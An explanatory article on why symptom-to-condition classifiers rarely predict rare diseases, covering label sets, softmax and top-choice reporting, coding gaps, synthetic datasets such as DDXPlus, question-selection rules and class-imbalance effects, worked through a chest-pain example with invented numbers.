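# Symptom-to-condition classifiers and differential diagnosis: why rare conditions receive no predictions and how to keep them in the output

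## What a symptom classifier produces and what a differential diagnosis needs

A symptom-to-condition classifier is a program that takes a patient's symptoms and assigns a probability to each condition on a fixed list. Telemedicine services use such programs to support doctors, and online symptom checkers use them to advise the public. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A clinician draws it up early and shortens it as answers and test results come in. Many classifiers report only the condition with the highest probability, although the probabilities for the whole list would seem to provide most of a differential diagnosis. As a result, a rare condition may never appear in the output, even for the patients who have it.

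Computers were producing lists of possible diagnoses long before they learned from patient records. In *The accuracy vs. coverage trade-off in patient-facing diagnosis models*, Kannan, Fries and colleagues (2019) trace this work back to expert systems for doctors such as Internist-1 and DXplain, both described by their makers in the 1980s, and QMR (Quick Medical Reference). Each system matched a patient's findings against disease knowledge written down by experts and returned a differential. Consumer symptom checkers later put similar programs online, where patients enter their own symptoms and answer follow-up questions. As hospitals moved to electronic records, researchers began to train classifiers on past patients and their recorded diagnoses, with no expert writing the rules. Since the early 2020s, people have also described their symptoms to general-purpose language models, which answer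 in free text and have no fixed list of conditions.

### From symptoms to a single name

Kannan and colleagues built their model in the usual way, by taking outpatient records from Stanford Health Care, covering 79,355 patients and 164 diseases, and coding every symptom as present (1), absent (-1) or unknown (0). Unknown was by far the most common value, since the average case had only about 15 findings marked present and 8 marked absent. Absent and unknown need separate codes because a patient who denies having a fever has given evidence, unlike one who was never asked. Other systems accept richer answers. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a set of about 1.3 million synthetic patients for training diagnostic programs, includes questions with several possible answers, so one question about where the pain is replaces separate questions about arms, ankles and so on.

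From these inputs the classifier computes a score for each condition. In the simplest version the score is a sum:

score of condition k = b_k + (the weights that condition k gives to the patient's findings)

The program learns the weights from past cases. In the Stanford model, headache and neck stiffness raised the score for meningitis, and a note that the patient had no neck stiffness lowered it. The constant b_k is the score before anyone enters a symptom. Neural networks compute the score in a more complicated way, but in this study they did no better overall than the plain sum.

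Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of condition k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all conditions)

With three conditions scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. They always add up to 100%, so raising one condition's score lowers the probabilities of the others. If a new symptom raises the middle score from 1 to 2, the probabilities become 46.8%, 46.8% and 6.3%. The last condition loses almost a third of its probability even though its score has not changed. The label set is the fixed list of conditions among which the classifier divides the 100%. If a patient's disease is missing from the label set, the classifier still divides the full 100% among the wrong conditions.

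The last step is often the top-choice rule (argmax), which reports the condition with the highest probability and drops the rest. The rule is common because it gives the fewest wrong names if the probabilities are sound, which is the right goal when all errors are equally serious. Kannan and colleagues scored their models this way, counting every error equally, but conceded that this was a simplification, since a mistake about a disease that needs urgent care can do far more harm. The rule also hides uncertainty, because the output is the same whether a condition wins with 98% or with 34% against two rivals at 33%.

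### What clinicians keep open, and why

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, and forms a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until the explanation is good enough to act on. The working diagnosis may be a single condition, but it typically begins as a fairly broad list, which shrinks as new findings change the probabilities. When one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's risk factors. Treatment can begin before the diagnosis is certain, once the remaining doubt is small enough for a sound decision, and the patient's response to treatment provides further evidence.

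One reason to keep a list of possible conditions is that even experts often cannot identify the right one from symptoms alone. Kannan and colleagues cite a panel of twenty medical experts who agreed on diagnoses for a standard set of 45 written cases. The panel's first choice was right in 72.1% of cases, and the right condition was among its first three in 84.3%. These are textbook-style cases, and some included laboratory results that an online symptom checker would not have.

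Fansi Tchango and colleagues point out that a doctor's differential also guides the choice of further questions, and that medical exams then rule out most of the conditions on it. Dropping a condition too early is therefore worse than ranking it fifth, because nobody orders the test that would have found it. Clinicians also have to consider some conditions even when they are unlikely, because delay does serious harm. Doctors call these must-not-miss conditions.

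A list of 164 conditions for every patient would not help a clinician, who needs several names, some indication of how likely each is, and some regard for the consequences of leaving a condition out. The top-choice rule supplies only one name. The data that researchers train on encourage this. Fansi Tchango and colleagues found that the most commonly used public datasets for automatic diagnosis recorded only the disease each patient had, with no differential. Their own dataset records both, along with a severity level for each of its 49 conditions. Kannan and colleagues would have preferred to train on ranked lists, but the lists in medical records are not reliably in the right order, so they trained their model to pick a single disease and used its scores to rank the others.

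### Three meanings of "rare"

People who complain that a classifier ignores rare conditions may mean different things by "rare". In law, it refers to how many people in the whole population have a disease. The European Union's limit is fewer than 5 people in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000, according to *Orphan designation*, an overview by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). *Computer-assisted initial diagnosis of rare diseases* (Alves, Piñol and colleagues, 2016) gives the United States limit as 200,000 people, which is not far from the European share. The European definition comes from the law on orphan medicines, the drugs for rare diseases. A new regulation, published on 3 December 2026, absorbs that law and will mostly apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the paediatric research network EPTRI. The draft regulation kept the limit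 of 5 in 10,000, according to *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, a summary by the law firm CMS. EMA estimates that about 36 million people in the EU, or 1 in 12, have a rare disease.

To someone training a classifier, "rare" usually means that the training data hold few cases. A disease can be rare in the data but common in the population, or the reverse. Kannan and colleagues used only patients aged 18 to 50, so a disease of old age could be scarce in their records even if it was common in California. In DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients, some diseases have such low incidence (the rate of new cases) that the generating program would hardly ever have produced them. Fansi Tchango and colleagues therefore raised every rate below 10% to 10%, so even a very rare disease can be well represented in the training set.

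Emergency doctors use "rare" to mean an uncommon but dangerous cause of a common complaint. Most headaches are harmless, for example, but a few are caused by meningitis. What matters to these doctors is how many of the patients who come in with a headache have meningitis, and how much harm would result from sending one of them home, not whether meningitis meets a legal definition of a rare disease.

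The different meanings of "rare" matter because they call for different remedies. A classifier trained on only four cases of a disease may not have learned to recognise it, in which case it needs more data or another source of knowledge. One trained on plenty of cases may recognise the disease well and still rank it below more common conditions. Here, a rare condition is one that affects a very small share of the patients in a classifier's training data or of the patients it is used for, whatever the condition's legal status.

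### A chest-pain example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 10,000 people seek help for chest pain. Most have strained a muscle. Many have reflux, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet, and some have coronary disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart. Twenty have an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner layer of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of the artery wall apart. It can kill within hours. A sudden pain that patients describe as tearing suggests this condition.

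| Condition | Patients | Share of all patients | Share of them with sudden tearing pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 6,000 | 60% | 1% |
| Reflux | 2,980 | 29.8% | 0.5% |
| Coronary disease | 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| Aortic dissection | 20 | 0.2% | 60% |

A condition's prior is its share of patients before anyone knows their symptoms, so the prior of dissection is 0.2%. Its posterior is its probability once the symptoms are known. The last column gives the evidence needed to get from the prior to the posterior. Tearing pain is 60 times as frequent in dissection as in muscle strain, so the likelihood ratio between the two conditions is 60. But strain has 300 times as many patients, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining these two ratios.

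Dissection in this example is rare in two of the three senses. It is an uncommon and dangerous cause of a common complaint, and a classifier trained on these patients would have only 20 cases to learn from, 12 of them with the characteristic pain. The legal sense does not apply directly, because it is based on prevalence in the whole population. The rate here, one in 500, is four times the European limit, but it covers only people with chest pain.

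### What "no predictions" looks like

Now suppose that these 10,000 patients also answer questions about many symptoms besides tearing pain, and a classifier uses the answers to give its top-ranked condition for each patient. A confusion matrix of the results has a row for each true condition and a column for each predicted condition. These counts are also invented.

| True condition | Named strain | Named reflux | Named coronary | Named dissection |
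|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain (6,000) | 5,700 | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Reflux (2,980) | 200 | 2,700 | 80 | 0 |
| Coronary disease (1,000) | 60 | 90 | 850 | 0 |
| Aortic dissection (20) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The classifier predicted the right condition for 9,250 of 10,000 patients, an accuracy of 92.5%. It never predicted dissection, so the last column is empty. If it had correctly predicted all twenty dissections and its other predictions had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen to 92.7%, a difference that a developer comparing two versions of the program could easily attribute to chance.

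Measuring each condition separately exposes the gap. Recall, the share of patients with a condition for whom the output names it, is 95% for strain, 85% for coronary disease and 0 out of 20 for dissection. Precision is the share of times the classifier is right when it names a condition. The classifier never names dissection, so its precision for dissection is zero divided by zero. The documentation for *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a function in the popular Python machine learning library scikit-learn, calls precision undefined in this case. By default, the function returns 0 and issues a warning.

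The average of these figures depends heavily on how the developer weights the conditions. If each condition counts in proportion to its patients, average recall is 92.5%, the same as accuracy, and the twenty dissections have little effect on it. If each condition counts equally, average recall falls to 67.7%. For precision, the function also has an option that leaves undefined values out of the average. With the same classifier output, the equally weighted precision is 67.4% if dissection is entered as zero and 89.9% if it is left out.

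Zeros are hard to interpret when a condition has few cases. Developers usually test a classifier on patients they have held back from training, often a tenth of the total. A tenth of these patients would include about two dissections, so recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the tenth included none, recall would also be undefined, and the function would by default print 0 for that as well, provided dissection was on the list of conditions to report. Only the count of true cases, which scikit-learn calls the support, distinguishes a condition that the classifier missed from one that had no cases in the test set. Unless the developer supplies that list, the function leaves out any condition that is absent from both the true diagnoses and the predictions.

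A confusion matrix also leaves out the probabilities. The ten dissections that the classifier labeled as coronary disease may each have had a dissection probability of 30%, just below the probability of coronary disease, or of 0.01%, and the matrix would be the same. The average posterior probability of dissection among the twenty patients who had it distinguishes these cases. If that average is far above the prior of 0.2%, and above the average for the other patients, the classifier's probabilities reflected the evidence and the top-choice rule discarded it. If the average is about 0.2% in both groups, the classifier hasn't learned to distinguish the dissection patients from the others, and changing how it reports its results won't identify them.

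## Conditions and findings the classifier never receives

A classifier can give aortic dissection a probability only if dissection is in its label set. For that probability to be useful, the training data must also have included recognisable dissections, and somebody must have asked the patient about the pain. Adjusting the scores afterwards cannot make up for a missing label, missing training cases or missing information about the patient's pain.

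### Why developers shorten the list

Kannan and colleagues excluded very rare diseases from their list of 164, then measured how a longer list affects accuracy. They tested their models on 39 diseases. A model trained on only those 39 ranked the correct disease first in 49.6% of cases on average. They then added up to 100 other diseases to the training data, chosen because a doctor might need to rule them out or because they are common in telemedicine. Top-1 accuracy fell to 33%. Top-3 accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every ten diseases added, and top-20 accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.6%.

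The design of the test accounts for much of this. No test patient had any of the hundred added diseases, so each addition could only supply another wrong answer. In real use, a patient with one of those diseases could get a correct answer only if it had been added.

Developers of other classifiers face a similar incentive. In the chest-pain example, removing dissection from the label set and its twenty patients from the test set would raise accuracy as much as recognising all twenty, with far less work.

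Accuracy therefore means little unless the developer reports how many conditions the program can name. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) restricted a public symptom dataset to six common conditions. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) used 24 conditions and 240 test cases, and its fine-tuned model found every case of malaria, migraine and pneumonia. Short lists are fine for comparing methods, but as Kannan and colleagues point out, someone who opens a symptom checker may have any of thousands of diseases, and accuracy measured on a short list will not hold for them.

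Some researchers set an explicit cut-off. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), which classifies epileptic seizures from recordings of brain activity, included only seizure types with at least 12 patients, because training with fewer would have been unstable. That is a sensible reason, but it means a condition can be excluded just because it is rare.

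### One billing code for many diseases

Coding systems limit which rare conditions a developer can add to a classifier's list. Hospital records usually identify diagnoses by codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use mainly for billing. Orphanet, a reference database, keeps a much finer list of rare diseases. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) matches Orphanet's 6,527 rare disorders to other coding systems. In ICD-10, the most widely used version, 97.4% of the disorders correspond to some code, but only 6.4% have a code that means exactly the same thing. The newer ICD-11 has exact codes for 14.7% in its main statistical list. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records, has exact codes for 94.8%, so a developer with access to SNOMED CT codes could identify many more rare disorders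 individually.

A rare disease that has no exact code usually shares a broader one. *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* matched 5,664 Orphanet codes to 1,700 Spanish ICD-10 codes, some of which cover fifty or more rare diseases. The shared code may also cover a common condition. *Enhanced rare disease mapping for phenome-wide genetic association in the UK Biobank* gives the example of Leiner's disease, which Orphanet matches to the code for infantile seborrhoeic dermatitis, a common skin condition of newborns. A classifier trained on that code would treat a baby with Leiner's disease as a case of dermatitis. This is arguably worse than leaving the baby out of the training data, because the baby's unusual findings then raise the score of the common condition.

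But doctors often write the specific diagnosis in their notes, and software can look for it there. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu et al., 2026) used a language model to search the notes of 1,000 hospital patients for rare diseases. The model flagged 223 patients, and four medical students confirmed rare diseases in 145 of them. Those 145 patients had 192 diagnoses covering 120 rare diseases. That is enough cases to test a diagnostic program, but far too few to train one, since each disease has fewer than two cases on average.

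### How DDXPlus changes the frequencies

Synthetic patients avoid the coding problem because the program that generates them assigns each patient's disease. But the program's designers have to decide how often each disease occurs and which patients to keep, and in DDXPlus both decisions affected rare conditions.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues started from a commercial knowledge base of 440 conditions, compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers. They kept the 49 in the group for cough, sore throat and breathing problems. The program drew a disease for each synthetic patient according to its incidence for the patient's age, sex and region. The team lacked some incidence figures for eight conditions and used prevalence instead. Prevalence is the share of people who have a disease at a given time, so it overstates diseases that last for years.

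Besides raising the lowest rates to 10%, they capped the highest at 100%. A rate can exceed 100% because people may catch the same illness several times a year. Without the cap, three conditions (colds, viral sore throats and anaemia) would have made up more than half of the dataset.

As a result, a model trained on DDXPlus learns that the most common disease is at most about ten times as frequent as the rarest, leaving aside differences by age, sex and region.

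| Condition | Real share of patients | Rate after the 10% minimum | Share of training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 60% | 60% | 54.6% |
| Reflux | 29.8% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Coronary disease | 10% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Aortic dissection | 0.2% | 10% | 9.1% |

In the altered training data, dissection is as common as coronary disease. Among the real patients, about 107 have sudden tearing pain, and 12 of those (11%) have a dissection. A model trained on the altered data would estimate the probability of dissection in these patients at 86%. It would predict dissection readily, but its probabilities would be far too high for an ordinary clinic. Someone who knows the real frequencies can correct them afterwards.

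Nobody can correct the next step in the same way. DDXPlus produced each patient's reference differential by entering all of the patient's symptoms into an existing rule-based diagnostic program, and discarded the patient if the program's list did not include their actual disease. Sometimes the program was at fault, and sometimes the patient had too few symptoms to suggest the disease. DDXPlus therefore excludes the patients whose disease was hardest to recognise, so a model trained on it gets no examples of them.

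This also makes the test easier, because the reference differential includes the true disease for every remaining patient. The team trained two existing systems on DDXPlus, and both kept the true disease somewhere on their lists for about 99% of test patients or more. Those figures are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on patients with unusual symptoms.

DDXPlus kept a 79-year-old woman with a spontaneous pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with no injury to explain it. The reference program ranked the condition seventh and last, at 6.0%, behind several heart conditions and acid reflux. She would have been left out of the dataset if the program had listed only six conditions. A doctor who reviewed the case called the diagnosis rare at her age but possible.

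The team also removed conditions from the reference differentials. The rule-based program could output all 440 conditions, so its lists sometimes included diseases outside the chosen 49. The team deleted an average of 1.78 such diseases per patient, which together held about 10% of the probability, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to total 100%. They had considered using an "other pathologies" entry instead, from which a model could have learned to flag patients who might have a disease outside its list.

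### When the description of the disease is thin

Some symptom checkers rely on written descriptions of diseases, so they can cover a condition without any patient records. Ada, a widely used one, combines a medical knowledge base with probability calculations and suggests up to five possible causes. Its disease descriptions come largely from published research, which is sparse for rare diseases.

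Pankow, Meißner-Bendzko and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Expert Knowledge Meets AI to Enhance Symptom Checker Performance*, used specialists' knowledge to try to improve the Ada app's description of Fabry disease, an inherited disorder in which harmful substances build up inside cells. Half of patients wait more than about ten years from the first signs to a diagnosis. Specialists described typical patients to the researchers, mentioning only symptoms that people could report themselves. The researchers turned the interviews into five model cases, which doctors at Ada's developer used to revise the description.

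Fourteen people with Fabry disease enrolled. The researchers excluded seven whose atypical mutations caused very unusual symptoms or none, and one with a cognitive impairment. Each of the remaining six used both the old and new versions in random order, and neither they nor the study doctors knew which was which.

The old version put Fabry disease first for one of the six patients, and the new version did so for two. Both versions listed it among the first three for three patients. Three participants preferred the new version, two preferred the old one and one had no preference. The researchers conclude that expert cases can improve accuracy, but the only improvement was that Fabry disease moved from second or third place to first for one patient. One of the study doctors also worked for Ada's developer.

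All three patients whom either version of the app identified had characteristic signs, such as burning pain in the hands and feet, dark red skin spots or reduced sweating. The specialists had mostly described typical cases, so the revision did little to help the app identify anyone else. Pankow and colleagues recommend adding atypical cases, which seems right. The seven people excluded for their mutations would have been good first additions, at least those with symptoms.

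### Questions that nobody asks

A program with a complete label set and a good description of every disease still needs the patient's findings. Most symptom checkers ask a limited number of questions and choose each one based on earlier answers. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce uncertainty the most on average. *MedKGI* (2025), a system that combines a language model with a map of diseases and symptoms, chooses its questions this way.

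The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For conditions with probabilities p, it is:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all conditions)

Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For a yes-or-no question:

expected information gain = H now − [P(yes) × H after yes + P(no) × H after no]

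Before any questions, the entropy over the four chest-pain conditions is 1.31 bits. Only 1.07% of patients answer "yes" when asked about sudden tearing pain. The other 98.9% answer "no", which hardly changes the probabilities. The question's expected information gain is about 0.007 bits, roughly half a percent of the initial entropy.

Another question is whether pressing on the chest makes the pain worse. If 70% of patients with muscle strain say yes, and 10% of patients with each of the other conditions do, this question has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. That is nearly 40 times the gain from asking about tearing pain, because the answer separates the large group with strain from everyone else. It does not help distinguish dissection from coronary disease or reflux. A checker that always picks the question with the highest expected gain will ask this one first, and will probably ask many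 similar questions before asking about tearing pain.

For patients who say yes, the entropy rises from 1.31 to 1.67 bits because the probability of dissection goes from 0.2% to 11%, which adds a serious possibility to consider. Any doctor would want to know this, but the higher entropy lowers the question's score in the formula. If nobody asks, the classifier receives the code for "unknown", and the 12 dissection patients with tearing pain look much like everyone else.

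Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how a system scores possible questions. *MedClarify* (2026) added a term to the information gain to encourage wider exploration, partly so that the system would overlook fewer rare conditions. Other researchers give extra weight to severe diseases. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes CASANDE, a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. One reward was for ruling out severe conditions that did not belong in the patient's differential.

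CASANDE and competing systems were scored on severe conditions by combining the share of relevant ones they kept on their lists with the share of irrelevant ones they ruled out. CASANDE scored 73.9%, against 69.4% for the best competing system. The severity reward contributed little, since versions of CASANDE without it still scored 73.3% to 73.6%. Training on full differentials mattered much more, as CASANDE's score dropped to 10.6% when it was trained only on the disease each patient had.

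The same comparison included BED, which selects questions by a Bayesian method and needs no training. BED named the right disease first for 99.5% of the synthetic patients after an average of 5.5 turns, but it found only 18.6% of their symptoms and relevant history and scored 10.8% on severe conditions. Despite its accurate first answers, BED gives a doctor very little information for building a differential.

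Two papers from 2026 give better evidence that severity should affect the choice of question. In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each question by how much it should reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis, giving errors a weight of 1 for the mildest disease and up to 3 for the most severe. They trained one language model to choose questions this way and an otherwise identical one to reduce entropy. The severity-weighted model misdiagnosed 4.55% of patients with severe diseases, compared with 6.45% for the entropy model, and asked an average of 0.14 more questions. Its overall accuracy was also higher, at 93.2% compared with 91.2%. The benefit appeared only after several questions. When the models could ask only one, the entropy model missed slightly fewer severe cases.

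Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, also counted the harm of leaving a severe disease off the final list. Their system, CaRDI, keeps one set of probabilities for the leading diagnosis and another for the alternatives worth retaining. Choosing questions by clinical risk instead of entropy cut their combined measure of harm by 21.5% and their measure of omitted severe diseases from 39.0 to 29.9. Removing the separate probabilities for alternatives raised the omission measure to 49.4, which was worse than going back to entropy, while first-place accuracy stayed above 95%. CaRDI's lists were long, though, averaging about 15 diseases.

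I would not expect these gains to carry over to truly rare conditions, because all the figures come from DDXPlus, with its 10% minimum.

Two-thirds of the test patients in Li and colleagues' study had a severe disease. In the chest-pain example, a patient with an unexplored complaint has a 29.8% chance of reflux and a 0.2% chance of dissection. If the penalty is 1 for missing reflux and 3 for missing dissection, reflux adds 0.298 to the expected penalty for answering "strain" and dissection adds 0.006. The penalty for missing dissection would have to be about 150 for the two to contribute equally.

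A simpler solution is to reserve some questions for dangerous conditions, however unlikely they are. The rule-based program behind DDXPlus does roughly this. According to Fansi Tchango and colleagues, it first asks questions that could rule out the most diseases, then asks about the diseases on its list with the highest risk of death or serious harm. Asking all 10,000 chest-pain patients about tearing pain would find 12 of the 20 with dissections and miss the other eight, who would answer no. It would also flag 95 people who have something else.

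General-purpose language models can ask any question, but this does not seem to solve the problem. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models interviewed simulated patients, many of whom had several conditions at once. In closer tests, one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, kept asking about the diagnosis that the opening symptoms suggested. It asked more questions than a simple decision tree but gained less information.

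### Letting the classifier answer "none of these"

No label set will ever be complete, so a classifier also needs a way to answer "none of these". In open-set recognition, the classifier names a condition if the patient seems to have one on its list, and gives that answer otherwise.

In *Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, Prabhu, Kannan and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on simulated patients. Their label set contained 160 very common diseases. For the test, they added 160 diseases that the models had never seen, picking ones with similar symptoms to those in the label set. For example, the label set included actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun exposure, but not melanoma.

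One study compared three methods for handling diseases outside the classifier's label set. The simplest returns "none of these" when the highest probability falls below a threshold. The second adds a background category to the label set and trains it on a small number of cases from 160 further diseases. The third uses those extra cases to train the classifier to spread its probability evenly when a disease is unfamiliar. When each method was set to wrongly name a listed disease for 10% of patients with unlisted diseases, the background category was right for 79.3% of patients with listed diseases, compared with 74.8% for the threshold and 75.2% for the even-spreading method. When the background category was allowed to wrongly name a listed disease for 30% of patients with unlisted diseases, its accuracy on listed diseases rose to 95.8%.

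A threshold alone is unreliable because a model can give a wrong diagnosis such a high probability that no reasonable threshold would catch the error. One simulated patient had jaw pain and muscle spasms after an injury, caused by tetanus, which was not on the list. A model without special training for unseen diseases gave whiplash a probability of 95%. For a newborn with Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, the model gave viral pneumonia a probability of over 99%, and a version with a background category made the same mistake.

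Later work on other kinds of medical data shows the same trade-off. *OpenClinicalAI* (2023), on Alzheimer's disease, reports that a conventional model with a rejection option recognised only 54.8% of the Alzheimer's patients and 33.3% of the healthy participants. The model passed most of the rest of these two groups to a clinician as "unknown", yet still misdiagnosed 11.1% of the people who belonged to neither group.

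Suppose the chest-pain developer removes dissection from the label set and has the program answer "none of these" to anyone with tearing pain. The program would give that answer to 12 of the 20 dissection patients, but also to 95 patients whose conditions are in the label set. A clinician who sees the answer knows to examine the patient further, but the answer doesn't point to the aorta.

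## How common conditions outscore rare ones

A classifier can include aortic dissection among its labels and still never predict it, even when a patient reports tearing pain. The probability it assigns to dissection may be correct but always lower than that of a more common condition, or its training data may have included too few dissections for it to learn a sound probability. Changing how the probabilities are reported helps only if they contain some evidence about dissection.

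### When strong evidence is too weak

Bayes' theorem can compare two conditions directly:

posterior of A ÷ posterior of B = (prior of A ÷ prior of B) × likelihood ratio of A against B

Condition A overtakes condition B only when the right-hand side is above 1, which requires a likelihood ratio larger than the prior of B divided by the prior of A. In the chest-pain example, dissection needs a ratio above 300 to overtake muscle strain, and tearing pain provides only 60. Tearing pain is also not enough for dissection to overtake the other two conditions, though the shortfall is smaller.

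| Condition | Likelihood ratio dissection needs to overtake it | Likelihood ratio from tearing pain | Posterior with tearing pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 300 | 60 | 56.1% |
| Coronary disease | 50 | 30 | 18.7% |
| Reflux | 149 | 120 | 13.9% |
| Aortic dissection | – | – | 11.2% |

Of the roughly 107 patients with sudden tearing pain, 60 have strain, 20 have coronary disease, 15 have reflux and 12 have dissection. Each condition's posterior is its share of these patients. The probability of dissection rises 56-fold but is still the lowest of the four.

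Dissection would still score below strain even if all twenty dissection patients had tearing pain. The likelihood ratio against strain would be 100, a third of the ratio required. For dissection to score higher, the pain would have to occur in fewer than 0.2% of strain patients instead of 1%.

A second finding can move dissection to first place. Suppose a nurse measures blood pressure in both arms and finds a large difference, which occurs in 30% of dissection patients and 3% of everyone else (again, invented numbers). If the two findings are independent within each condition, their likelihood ratios multiply, giving 600 for dissection against strain, and the probability of dissection rises to 56%. But a symptom questionnaire does not include blood pressure readings, and someone has to suspect dissection before they measure both arms.

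The same arithmetic applies to the classifier's scores, which are logarithmic. With correct probabilities, dissection starts 5.7 points behind strain (the natural logarithm of 300), and tearing pain adds 4.1 points (the natural logarithm of 60).

### Why the top-choice rule gives the best accuracy

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule gets more patients right than the top-choice rule, which names the condition with the highest posterior. Among patients with the same set of findings, the share who have condition k equals the posterior of k, so naming the condition with the highest posterior gives the most correct answers in that group. Every patient belongs to exactly one such group, so the rule also gives the most correct answers overall.

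Of the 107 patients with tearing pain, 60 have a strain and 12 have a dissection. If tearing pain were the only question, a classifier following the top-choice rule would predict strain for all 10,000 patients, with an accuracy of 60.0%. Predicting dissection whenever the pain is present would lower accuracy to 59.5% but raise recall for dissection from 0 to 60%. Most doctors would probably accept that trade, but a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it.

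The problem is therefore the objective. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that unequal frequencies are not a problem in themselves and that accuracy is a poor measure. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) make a similar point and instead use the balanced error, which averages the error rates of all conditions.

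Accuracy is even less informative when a program can assign several diagnoses to one visit. *Deep Learning Models to Predict Diagnostic and Billing Codes* describes models for a family medicine practice that were highly accurate but had much lower recall. Most of their correct answers were codes they rightly left off, which are of little use to a doctor.

### What a model can learn from twenty cases

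The probabilities so far have been correct. A model with only twenty dissections to learn from may get them wrong, in a way that depends on the type of model.

Naive Bayes counts how often each finding occurs in each condition, then multiplies these frequencies by the condition's prior. A finding that occurs in 10% of all dissections has a 12% chance of being absent from a sample of twenty dissection patients. If it is absent, the model records a frequency of zero. The next dissection patient who has the finding then gets a probability of zero for dissection, whatever else they report, because the zero makes the whole product zero. This hardly ever happens for strain, because the model has 6,000 strain patients to count.

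The usual fix, called smoothing, adds one imaginary patient with the finding and one without it to each condition. This removes the zeros but can make an irrelevant finding count in favour of a rare condition. Suppose one patient in a thousand has an itchy elbow, whatever their condition. The twenty dissection patients probably include nobody with an itchy elbow, so smoothing sets the frequency at 1 in 22 for dissection, compared with about 7 in 6,002 for strain. The model would then treat an itchy elbow as favouring dissection over strain by 39 to 1.

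A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into groups called leaves. The probability of a condition is its share of the training patients in a leaf. Developers often set a minimum leaf size so that these probabilities are not based on only three or four people. If the training data contain twenty dissections and the minimum is 80, dissection can at best tie for the highest probability. Even a leaf with all twenty would contain at least 60 other patients, spread over three conditions, so at least one of those conditions would have twenty patients or more.

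Logistic regression adds up weights, as in the scoring formula from the first section. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, because a weight based on a few cases can be large by chance. A large weight for tearing pain in dissection improves the model's fit for only 12 patients, so the penalty shrinks it more than a weight based on thousands of patients. If the penalty halved the 4.1 points from tearing pain and changed nothing else, the probability of dissection would be 1.6% instead of 11.2%.

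Logistic regression can also underestimate rare events even without a penalty term. King and Zeng (2001) studied this for political events such as wars in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. If all the cases are arranged along a line by how warlike their circumstances are, fitting the model is like finding the point that best separates war from peace. Thousands of peaceful cases show clearly how far peace extends towards the warlike end. A handful of wars will probably not include those that arose in the least warlike circumstances, so wars appear to start further along the line than they do. The model therefore places the boundary too close to the wars and gives them too low a probability.

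For a simple model with one explanatory variable whose effect is already known, King and Zeng give an approximate size for the error in the constant:

error ≈ (share of events − 0.5) ÷ (number of cases × share of events × share of non-events)

When events are rare, the error is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With twenty dissections it is −0.025, which would turn a probability of 0.2% into 0.195%. With four it would be about −0.125, which would lower the probability by roughly an eighth.

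Their simulations showed larger errors for some individual cases. The simulations compared ordinary logistic regression with a corrected version that also allows for uncertainty in the weights. With 20,000 cases and an event rate of 0.15%, or about 30 events, the two methods' predicted probabilities differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. That difference matters a great deal when estimating the probability of a war. But adding 1.8 points to the 11.2% for dissection would still leave it behind reflux, so this bias is unlikely to explain why a condition with twenty cases never comes first. The bias is also easy to overlook because the model's average probability still matches the share of events in the training data.

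### Why neural networks push rare conditions down

Neural networks learn in small steps. After each training patient, the usual method changes the score of dissection in proportion to this difference:

(1 if the patient has dissection, otherwise 0) − the current probability of dissection

Suppose training starts with each of the four conditions at 25%. Each of the 9,980 patients without dissection pushes the dissection score down by 0.25, for a total of 2,495. Each of the twenty patients with dissection pushes it up by 0.75, for a total of 15. The downward pushes shrink as the probability of dissection falls, and the two sides balance when its average probability reaches the prior, 0.2%.

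Much of this downward pressure is justified, because dissection really is rare. But the same training steps also determine which combinations of symptoms the network learns to detect, and the twenty dissections have little influence on that. If the network trains on batches of 32 patients, about 94% of the batches contain no dissection. As a result, errors on common classes fall quickly at the start of training, while errors on rare classes rise and then improve slowly, as De Alvis and Seneviratne (2024) describe in *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements*.

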